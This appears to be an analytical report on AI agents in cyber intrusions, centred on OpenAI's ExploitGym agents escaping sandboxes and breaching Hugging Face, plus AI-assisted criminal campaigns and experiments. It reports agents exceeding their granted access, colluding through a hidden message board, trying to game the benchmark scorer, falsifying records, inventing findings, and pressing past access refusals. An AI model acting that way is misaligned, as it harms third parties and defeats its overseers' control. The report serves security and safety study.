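The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must turn a vulnerability into a working attack and prove that the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber work. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were also less inclined than usual to refuse such work.

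Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which led AISI's chart for The Last Ones that month. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to work for long periods and to collaborate with other agents.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes connect to an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which fetched packages from the internet and passed them on. The sandboxes were separate from one another, but agents in all of them could reach this service.

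Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a given vulnerability can be exploited. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent with an unsolvable task and a very large token budget had plenty of time to look for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI found that the longer agents could work, the more likely they were to join the rule-breaking.

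### From first connection to public disclosure

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach a public website through the package service, and later that day start using the service to leave one another messages |
| 9 July | Agents take full control of a sandbox's virtual machine and of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
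| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server disclose its own credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 11–12 July, overnight | Agents gain administrative access across several clusters |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code; the last recovered action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
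| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face recovered actions spanning about four and a half days, with one every 22 seconds on average. Some took place on Modal before the agents reached Hugging Face's own systems. On those systems, just under 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of credentials and the last recovered action. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. A person trying one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 working days to try as many.

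The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. Less than 13 hours after their first command on one of these servers, they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines that Kubernetes manages together). They could have done a lot of harm with that access, but they seem to have used some of it carefully. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that whenever the agents sent a cloud provider a destructive request, they asked it only to simulate the result.

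### How each boundary fared

#### The sandbox

On 9 July, two agents working separately each broke out of their sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine that contained it. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got around those controls through the package service, which other agents had been using to reach the internet since the day before.

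#### The package service

The sandboxes had no internet connection of their own, but Artifactory was allowed to fetch from the internet. The agents found flaws in it, including at least one zero-day, that let them choose which addresses it fetched from. Artifactory therefore failed as a boundary between the sandboxes and the internet.

OpenAI had already repaired the service once, after discovering an earlier compromise. On 6 July it brought a rebuilt copy online, removed the login that agents had shared, and blocked the functions they had abused. Three early attempts to get out through the new copy failed, but agents succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild. But OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations only on 7 July, so the repairs withstood them for about a day at most.

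The agents later took over the service itself. On 13 July they exploited a flaw in how it processed packages to run their own code on it, then stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. Anyone with that key could make new administrator credentials, so deleting a rogue account would not have shut the agents out.

#### Outside accounts

Once on the internet, the agents collected credentials that people had left in public places. According to OpenAI, they used these to access four accounts, each on a different service. They used one account as a relay and staging area and another for storage, and only read from the other two. The credentials were valid, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw in any of the services.

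Modal's isolation of customer containers is the clearest example of a boundary that held. One customer was running an application that required no login, and the agents exploited it to gain full control inside that customer's container. They did not get from there into Modal's platform, and Modal has confirmed that its isolation, which protected its other customers, was not compromised. It is unclear how hard the agents tried to get further, because the container already gave them an internet-connected machine that they could use against Hugging Face.

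#### Hugging Face's workers

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets on servers called workers. The leaked user credentials let the agents write to the site, and they exploited two weaknesses in the processing. In the first, a malicious dataset pointed a worker at files on the worker's own machine, and the worker returned their contents, including credentials. The second was template injection, in which a worker runs text in a dataset's configuration as code.

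This boundary failed in two stages, about eleven and a half hours apart. After the first stage, the agents could read some of a worker's secrets, but they could not run commands on it until the second. In between, other agents reproduced the first method and tried the stolen credentials.

The agents then controlled the workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. They left instructions there, and the workers collected them and put the results back in the same place. This would have been hard to stop with egress control, since a worker that processes Hugging Face datasets has a legitimate reason to contact Hugging Face.

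#### The clusters

Each worker had a machine identity, and on at least one worker that identity had more rights than its job required. An agent used it to gain full control of the underlying machine. The agent also read a stored credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and used it to list about 54 destinations. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes a single shared credential with full administrator rights.

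A similar boundary stopped another agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. It broke into a different worker by the same method and obtained the temporary credentials of the machine that worker ran on. The credentials let it read information about the machine and the program on it, but the cluster denied its requests for a wider list of what was running and for the cluster's stored secrets. The two agents used different models, so skill may explain some of the difference in outcome. But this agent's credentials also carried narrow rights, while the successful agent had found a credential with broad rights.

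Accounts of the damage differ somewhat. OpenAI confirms that the agents gained full control of at least one production machine and administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, and that in another cluster they had a program with control of its host machine. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the number of machines at 11 and says a single stored object contained 136 production keys. Intelliway is a secondary source, so its higher figures are less certain, but they are consistent with OpenAI's "at least one".

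#### The private network

Hugging Face's source code repositories required a login and accepted connections only from machines on the company's private network. But the key for joining that network was among the secrets stored in the cluster, so anyone who broke into the cluster could take it. The agents used the key to enrol the Modal container they controlled. Intelliway counts 181 enrolments over the whole campaign.

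The network boundary therefore failed because of a credential, not a flaw in the network software. It also delayed the agents very little. According to OpenAI's timeline, the Modal container joined the private network at 22:59 on 12 July, and the agents were downloading source code by 00:50, less than two hours later.

#### The source code

The agents downloaded four private repositories. They also changed one and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which triggered an automated job that ran a harmless connection test for them. This could have been the start of an attack on Hugging Face's software and, through it, on the company's users.

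Nobody merged the proposed change, and no release included it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its container images and published packages were clean and that it found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents had gotten past the controls that kept the code private, but they never seriously tested the ones between a proposed change and live software, perhaps because they had no use for changing that software.

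### Hundreds of agents sharing what they found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how agents that were supposed to work alone came to work together. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the improvised message board in the package service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% joined.

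The message board got around the problem of lost credentials, which had held agents back in the academic tests. A credential posted there stayed available to all the agents, even if the one that found it had run out of tokens. One GPT-5.6 agent used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

The board also let agents divide up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could use the results. When one agent showed that a malicious dataset worked against Hugging Face, and another reproduced it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in.

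Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. In July, OpenAI had said the models were looking for the benchmark's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They held back the flags because they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They were trying to learn how to get past this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built it.

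The figures in this investigation are estimates. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 extremely long records and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents under study had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records, though only on a small scale. OpenAI set the dates that the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

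None of this casts much doubt on the scale, because the 70,000 messages and files survive as data. The conclusions about motive are less certain because they rely on what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully explain what they did, and on AI summaries of that writing.

### When did each company notice?

OpenAI had several warnings before July. In late May, agents got onto the internet through the package service, and an internal team saw one of them using an earlier message board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over the service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

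The agents kept their administrator access for more than a week. Their heavy use of the service took it down late on 4 July, which led to another alert. This time investigators found the compromise, took the service offline and reported the flaw to JFrog. But OpenAI treated the incident largely as a fault in one piece of software. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realize how much communication between the agents mattered. The evaluations resumed two days after the alert, and the agents built a new board the day after that.

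Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It uses language models to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals pointed to an intrusion. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the attack "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July at the earliest. By then the agents had been running commands on its workers for most of a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

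The attack tailed off partly because of the response to it and partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues found that these runs, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, were over by the morning of 12 July. The remaining agents still copied the source code. An attacker who wanted to stay in the network could have kept the runs going.

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack data. It then switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had tested that month, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, but Hugging Face could not determine from it which model had carried out the attack.

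OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving the package service's identities. By then, agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In one run, agents used a signing key that earlier agents had left in the service. In another, they exploited a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched on that machine.

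Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud secret store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI regards this as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, but it shows how much agents can do while people investigate an alert.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

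OpenAI has since restricted its research network much more tightly. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it reached this conclusion, and staff might not have acted on the alert. They had investigated the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

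### Were the methods new?

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and later described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, judged the attack "very sophisticated" and noted that JFrog, in its release notes, credits OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. OpenAI's models found some of these while reviewing the software after the attack, so the agents used fewer than eight.

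In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) argues that the incident reflects more on OpenAI's security than on AI. He says OpenAI ran hostile code in an environment not built for it, with a shared, connected service that every agent could reach. Sandbox designers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring. Elastic, which sells security software, likewise describes the path through Hugging Face in ordinary security terms: a foothold, escalation to the machine and the cluster, credential theft, and lateral movement.

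Horatau is right that the design was bad. The agents' separate sandboxes offered little isolation because they all shared Artifactory, a service with internet access. That made Artifactory a good target, but the agents still had to find previously unknown flaws in it, and they found at least three between late June and mid-July. Most attackers can't do that, so it's hard to see the incident as merely an operational failure.

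The movement inside Hugging Face was more conventional. Some of the flaws in the dataset processing were new, but they belonged to known types. The agents then mostly used credentials stored where a compromised program could read them, and identities with too many permissions. A capable human team would have recognised all of these opportunities. OpenAI says that agents don't change how intrusions work, and that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

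The agents' persistence and numbers were more unusual than their speed, and probably explain more of their success. Hundreds of agents could follow up a lead at once, they kept going after thousands of failures, and any success was soon available to all of them. Hugging Face says such tools lower the cost of a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign". Individual actions were fast, but the agents took half a day to get from reading a worker's files to running commands on it, and most of another to spread across the clusters. By comparison, the AWS intruder that Sysdig described gained administrator rights in eight minutes.

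The incident can't show how likely a single agent would be to do the same. It was one success from tens of thousands of runs, on computing capacity OpenAI was already paying for, and the main model was never available to the public. An attacker would have to pay for hundreds of agents and give them a way to share results, though the sharing would be easy to set up.

OpenAI also overstates how well Hugging Face was protected when it says the incident proves that agents can attack "hardened production environments". Hugging Face did have defences, including network restrictions on its code, but a shared credential gave administrator rights, and the key to the private network was stored inside a cluster that processed strangers' files. If the workers' credentials had carried fewer permissions, the main attack might have stalled where the GPT-5.6 agent's did.

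## What do attackers' agents do inside breached networks?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, but criminals and spies use agents to break into networks deliberately. They have to hide from the victim and often from the company that makes the model. Investigators usually see only part of such an operation.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks it detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

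Human operators chose the targets and built a harness that split each attack into small tasks, such as checking a credential, which looked legitimate individually. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Claude did most of the hands-on work. In one example, it found a flaw that let outsiders send requests through the victim's server, wrote an exploit and used it to gain a foothold. Inside networks, it collected credentials, tried them on databases and other internal systems, and worked out which accounts could access which systems. In one database theft, it identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a new account so the attackers could return.

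The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take.

Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. It doesn't say how it measured work, and the share depends heavily on the measure. In Anthropic's two worked examples, a person spent 2–10 minutes on a task that took Claude 1–4 hours, and 5–20 minutes on one that took 2–6 hours. At the midpoints, the human share of the time is only about 4–5%. The human share of the decisions is much larger, because the attack could not go ahead without human approval. The estimate therefore describes how much labour the group saved, and it can't show that Claude would have succeeded unsupervised.

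Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later, dos Santos found that Claude Opus models without a specialised harness still assumed that untested credentials would work.

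The evidence that the group used AI is strong, since Anthropic could see the requests and Claude's replies. Outsiders have much less evidence, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that outside researchers doubted the autonomy figure.

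Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over ten days, and notified affected organisations. But it saw signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams, so the bans may have ended Claude's part in the campaign but not every intrusion.

### A company breached in under ten hours

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker whose agents got much further into a single company. The attacker entered through a public interface meant for other programs and tunnelled into the internal network, where an agent mapped the company's services. Other agents searched its source code and found passwords and tokens that developers had left there. The tokens gave access to the system that stored the company's secrets, including master administrator credentials.

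The attacker then used the automated jobs that build the company's software to steal keys to its cloud. Some of those keys gave access to the company's AI models, which the attacker used for further work at the company's expense.

Nearly every step depended on a credential from an earlier one. Agents in academic tests often failed at such steps because they lost track of what they had found. The attackers' agents passed information to one another in structured text files, which probably helped them keep track.

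Unit 42 says human operators would normally need about two weeks to do the same work. If that means ten eight-hour days, the agents were about eight times as fast. The gain probably came from shorter pauses between steps, since Unit 42 found no zero-day and no exceptional skill in the attack.

Unit 42 describes the breach as autonomous, but its diagram shows a person setting the objectives and making the important decisions. Its evidence of AI use includes parallel calls to several frontier models, the text files, and scripts that appeared to be machine-written. The attacker also claimed during ransom negotiations to have used frontier models, but this is weak evidence because an extortionist benefits from seeming formidable.

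One control, branch protection, did stop the attacker from planting backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. Branch protection sets rules for who can change important code and how, and it often requires another person's approval. A stolen credential normally carries only its owner's rights, so an attacker can't use it to give that approval.

The attacker could still return, however, because the agents had set up overlapping access through login keys, cloud accounts, small cloud programs and the build system. Unit 42 advises companies to cut off all such access at the same time, since an intruder can use any remaining route to restore the others.

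Agents also leave traces that defenders can look for, such as the structured text files in this case. Unit 42's November review of several campaigns, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), also reports that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinct traces as they automated intrusions across multiple platforms.

### Hundreds of footholds and twelve domains

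The PaperCut campaign gives a better idea of how often attackers get from a foothold in a network to control of it. PaperCut is software that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker published an advisory about flaws that let outsiders run code on a PaperCut server. Four days later, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on the flaws.

GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through a network of decoy sensors, reconstructed the timeline. The attacker used hundreds of agents running in OpenAI's Codex harness, but with a DeepSeek model instead of an OpenAI one. The agents compared the repaired software with the old version, developed an attack and tested it in a private lab. The attacker started from an empty workspace and ran code on a real victim's server in Australia just under four hours later. The attacker gained control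 of that victim's domain about two hours and twenty minutes after that.

The full campaign began the next morning and reached at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. GreyNoise's totals show how far the attacker got on each compromised server.

| What the attacker achieved | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code on the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Took operating system or domain secrets | 147 | 33% |
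| Became domain administrator | 12 | 3% |

The last figure may be one too low, because GreyNoise's country table lists no domain takeover in Australia, where its timeline puts the first.

PaperCut runs with full rights on a Windows server by default, so the attacker usually did not need to escalate privileges on that machine. The attacker still had to move from there to control of the domain. When this succeeded, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school.

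The 3% is not a success rate for lateral movement, because the attacker did not follow up on every foothold, and some of the other 383 organisations might have fallen too. But the attacker gained control of domains in only three ways, all of which relied on weaknesses that were already there:

- The server held a privileged credential that also worked on the machine controlling the domain.
- The organisation had not repaired Active Directory flaws known since 2021.
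- PaperCut ran on the domain's controlling machine itself, or under a domain administrator's account.

In the third situation, the attacker barely had to move through the network. These takeovers are good evidence that agents can exploit neglected networks quickly and in bulk, but much weaker evidence about well-run ones. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web filter stopped the attack before the attacker gained a foothold.

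### What the PaperCut attacker left behind

The evidence of AI use comes from files the attacker left open to the public. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the security company blocked an attack on a PaperCut server, traced it to the attacker's machine and found a publicly accessible directory. It contained working notes, written from an assistant's viewpoint, that recorded what the "user" had requested, what had failed and what to try next. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, published in October 2026, also describes agent instructions found in the attacker's open directories.

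A person was still involved. Blackpoint found a note that the user had interrupted a long scan, and GreyNoise's timeline includes a request for permission to continue.

The notes also record failures, which published accounts of intrusions rarely count. On 1 September, the attacker's software was working through 517 targets, and one file lists 291 failed attempts by cause. In 161 of them, the attack reached its final trigger but the expected output never appeared. In another 60, the attacker could run code but failed to create an administrator account. Of these, 19 were denied access and at least 17 could not reach the expected domain.

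Sorting failures this way makes retries more useful. The PaperCut attacker could group the servers where the attack had failed for the same reason, change the code and run it again on that group. The software could work on 200 targets at once and make up to 100 rounds of attempts.

Much of the campaign's speed came from ordinary programs that the agents had helped to write. GreyNoise reports that the attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, which probably left no time for a model to reason about each one. Criminals ran fast automated attacks long before they had language models. Blackpoint thinks AI mattered most because it reduced the human effort needed to develop, correct and repeat the attack across hundreds of systems.

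The attacker did not fully control the automation. The attacker meant to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's totals include 20 compromised servers in eight of them. GreyNoise treats this as agents departing from their instructions, though it says the reason is uncertain. Blackpoint's findings suggest that some of these servers may have been compromised before their countries were excluded. The attacker changed the list during the campaign, and a later note contained instructions to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers.

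### A breached cloud as a base for other attacks

Some attackers use a breached network mainly to reach other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* disclosed a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which a financially motivated attacker stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and agent instructions into a system for scanning targets and collecting credentials. The agents fixed errors and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate to outsiders.

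The credentials belonged to third parties, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), so the case is weak evidence about lateral movement within the breached organisation. CyberInsider says the six hours included building the system as well as launching it, which would have left very little time for a defender who relied on attackers needing to prepare.

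Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, determined how the attacker used AI. It is unclear what ended the campaign or how many of the credentials worked.

### How much do the people still do?

Human control varies widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They ranged from attackers using Claude as an engineering assistant to groups of agents working on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

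Some of the more autonomous cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One attacker used a single stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of a victim's cloud in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and, in about 34 hours, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 corporate customers. Agents did nearly all of that work.

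In a Russian espionage operation, a person made each targeting decision, while the AI ran commands, collected credentials and moved through networks. At a North African government technology authority, the attackers used stolen remote-access credentials to take over the server that managed the organisation's accounts. They then copied more than 300,000 national identity records.

The same group used agents to rebuild its malware until a security product no longer detected it. These agents could fail repeatedly before the group used the malware on a victim, while an agent inside a monitored network may get only one chance.

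In these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. Greater autonomy lets one person attack more organisations with less work, but it doesn't by itself make each intrusion more damaging.

Anthropic could stop these attackers from using Claude by closing their accounts, but some could avoid this. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Because the key was the victim's, the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer, who also paid for it.

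### How often do attackers ask for help with each stage?

Guru and colleagues' study of banned Claude accounts comes closer to showing what most attackers do with AI than individual cases can. Of the accounts in the study, 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, while 67.3% used it to develop malicious software.

Guru and colleagues report that 22.5% of accounts used it for "privilege escalation and impact stages" combined, where impact means damage such as destroying or encrypting data. They don't give a separate figure for privilege escalation, though some secondary sources cite the 22.5% as if it were one.

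The counts by account combine privilege escalation and lateral movement, but the counts by action separate them. Of the 13,873 recorded actions, 2.4% (about 330) were privilege escalation and 0.7% (about 100) were lateral movement. Attacks on Active Directory, manipulation of cloud systems and escapes from containers were also less common than in real attacks generally.

These percentages don't show how often agents are useful inside networks, because many of the accounts counted may have belonged to people who never got into a network, or who wrote malicious software for others to use. Nobody has published how many account holders had a foothold, but if only one in ten did, the 54 accounts would be 65% of those with any reason to move laterally.

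The percentages count accounts whose owners used Claude for a stage, whether or not the attempt succeeded. One account may represent a single failed request or a campaign against dozens of companies.

Anthropic may also miss some stages more often than others. A request to write malicious software is fairly easy to recognise, but lateral movement with a valid password can look like routine administration. GTG-1002 exploited this by giving Claude tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The true share for lateral movement could therefore be higher, but the data don't show by how much.

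The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may also choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The PaperCut attacker, for example, used a DeepSeek model, so a count based on that monitoring would not include the attack.

The trend in the data is more informative than the levels, because many of these biases apply throughout. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that use of Claude to find accounts inside breached systems rose 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. These changes are modest and could partly reflect better detection, but they point towards more use of Claude after a breach, which fits the later cases. The data end in March 2026, before the PaperCut campaign and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

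Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, stress that attackers mainly use AI on their own machines, to build malicious software before an attack. Victims therefore would not have seen most of the AI use in the study, and may never learn that AI played a part.

### Which intrusions come to light?

Each of these cases became public because the attacker attracted someone's attention. GTG-1002 used a model whose maker was monitoring its use, and the PaperCut attacker left a directory open. The attacker in the ten-hour breach demanded a ransom, which tells the victim about the intrusion. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another operation that researchers documented from an exposed server, which had more than 900 successful exploits.

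An attacker who ran an open model privately, secured the server and quietly copied data might never appear in the published cases. Most attackers whose agents failed at the first login would also be missing, since few companies investigate a failed login in depth. It is unclear whether the published cases leave out more successes or more failures, so they can't support an estimate of how often agents succeed.

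Investigators then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in that report, but only 6.5% of the accounts in the broader study used Claude for lateral movement. The studies cover different periods and count different things, but some of the difference surely comes from Anthropic's choice of striking cases.

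Commercial interests push in the same direction. Unit 42 ends its account of the ten-hour breach by advertising a service against AI-driven threats. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, published *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) within weeks of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. The paper treats that report as proof of an active threat and calls for an "immediate shift" in defence. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because an account of Claude running an espionage campaign is embarrassing but also advertises Claude's abilities.

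Repeated coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. Three security companies published accounts of the PaperCut attacker's files, and many news outlets covered Google's credential case, but all this coverage describes only two operations. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That may well be right, but it is an assumption, and "in some capacity" includes uses as minor as translating an email.

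Details that weaken a company's story deserve more trust. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that Claude invented credentials, and GreyNoise could have reported 395 victims without mentioning that the attacker took control of only 12 domains. Attackers' records are also useful evidence because attackers kept them for their own use. The PaperCut notes had to be accurate about failures, or the next round of attempts would have gone to the wrong servers.

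## Do companies' own agents exceed the access they were given?

A company gives every agent it deploys some of the access that an attacker would have to break in to get. An agent that answers staff questions needs a login to the internal wiki, and one that manages backups may need to run commands on a server. Such agents sometimes gain more access than their owners intended, either unprompted, because an access control blocks their task, or because an outsider has steered them.

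### Escalation without an attacker

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) describes experiments on MegaCorp, a fictional company with a working network of servers and applications. Irregular gave its agents three office jobs: looking things up in the company wiki, storing backup files, and writing social media posts. The Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* reports that the agents ran on publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Irregular doesn't name the model behind each result.

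The agents' standing instructions did not mention security, hacking or vulnerabilities. They did stress that the work was important and that errors were no excuse for stopping. Developers often add instructions like these because they make agents finish more tasks.

Only the wiki experiment had no attacker. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. The answer was in a report that only administrators could open. A lead agent planned the research but could act only by giving orders to an analyst agent. The analyst could run code, use the internet and log in to the wiki as an ordinary user.

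When the wiki denied access, the analyst reported this and apologised. The lead had instructions to be tough on its subordinates and to reject refusals, so it sent the analyst back with increasingly frantic messages. It invented a furious board of directors and eventually ordered the analyst to exploit vulnerabilities. The analyst read the wiki software's source code, found a secret key the developers had left there, and used it to pose as an administrator. It then gave the user the restricted information.

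Another agent had explicitly told the analyst to attack, though no person had. Irregular calls this a feedback loop, which can arise when one agent isn't allowed to accept failure and the other can't succeed by permitted means.

Irregular's experiments don't show that agents can get past least privilege where a company has applied it properly. Irregular says that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards, including least privilege, but the wiki's secret key was in public source code, and the backup server held an administrator's password in a file the agent could read, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice. Many real companies make these mistakes, so it is useful to know that agents will exploit them.

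They also don't show how often this happens. Irregular's summary refers to "a meaningful fraction of runs", but the full report mostly uses the phrase "some runs" and gives no counts. In the backup and social media experiments, the agents usually refused to continue after a security control blocked them.

Irregular also cites two cases from outside its laboratory. In one, from February 2026, a coding agent wanted to shut down a web server but ran into an authentication check. It found another way to gain full rights on the machine and used it without asking. In the other case, a model took login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's. Irregular's linked source for the first case is a Reddit post, which is weaker evidence than its experiments, where it could read everything the agents did.

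The easiest remedy is to tell agents to leave security controls alone, but Irregular warns that this is unreliable. It recommends explicit stop conditions, which require an agent to halt in certain situations, such as when a system refuses it access. It also recommends monitoring agents for repeated attempts to cross a boundary. Irregular did not test either measure. Stop conditions would also make agents less useful, since some refusals are only glitches and some have a legitimate way around them.

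### The Australian Medicare portal

Three months after Irregular's report, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicine broke into a government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June 2026, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

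OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had found a way, without an account or password, to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It had started with the rights of an anonymous visitor, so this was a clear case of privilege escalation.

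There is no sign of lateral movement. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal records, taken credentials or set up lasting access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese knew of no wider compromise of the agency's network, though investigations were continuing in September.

The flaw in the portal let the agent in, and OpenAI was running the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, but neither fact fully explains why the agent kept trying after the first refusal. A similar case suggests a possible reason. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a "highly persistent" internal model that got past a block on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model's written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was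 ethical. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct.

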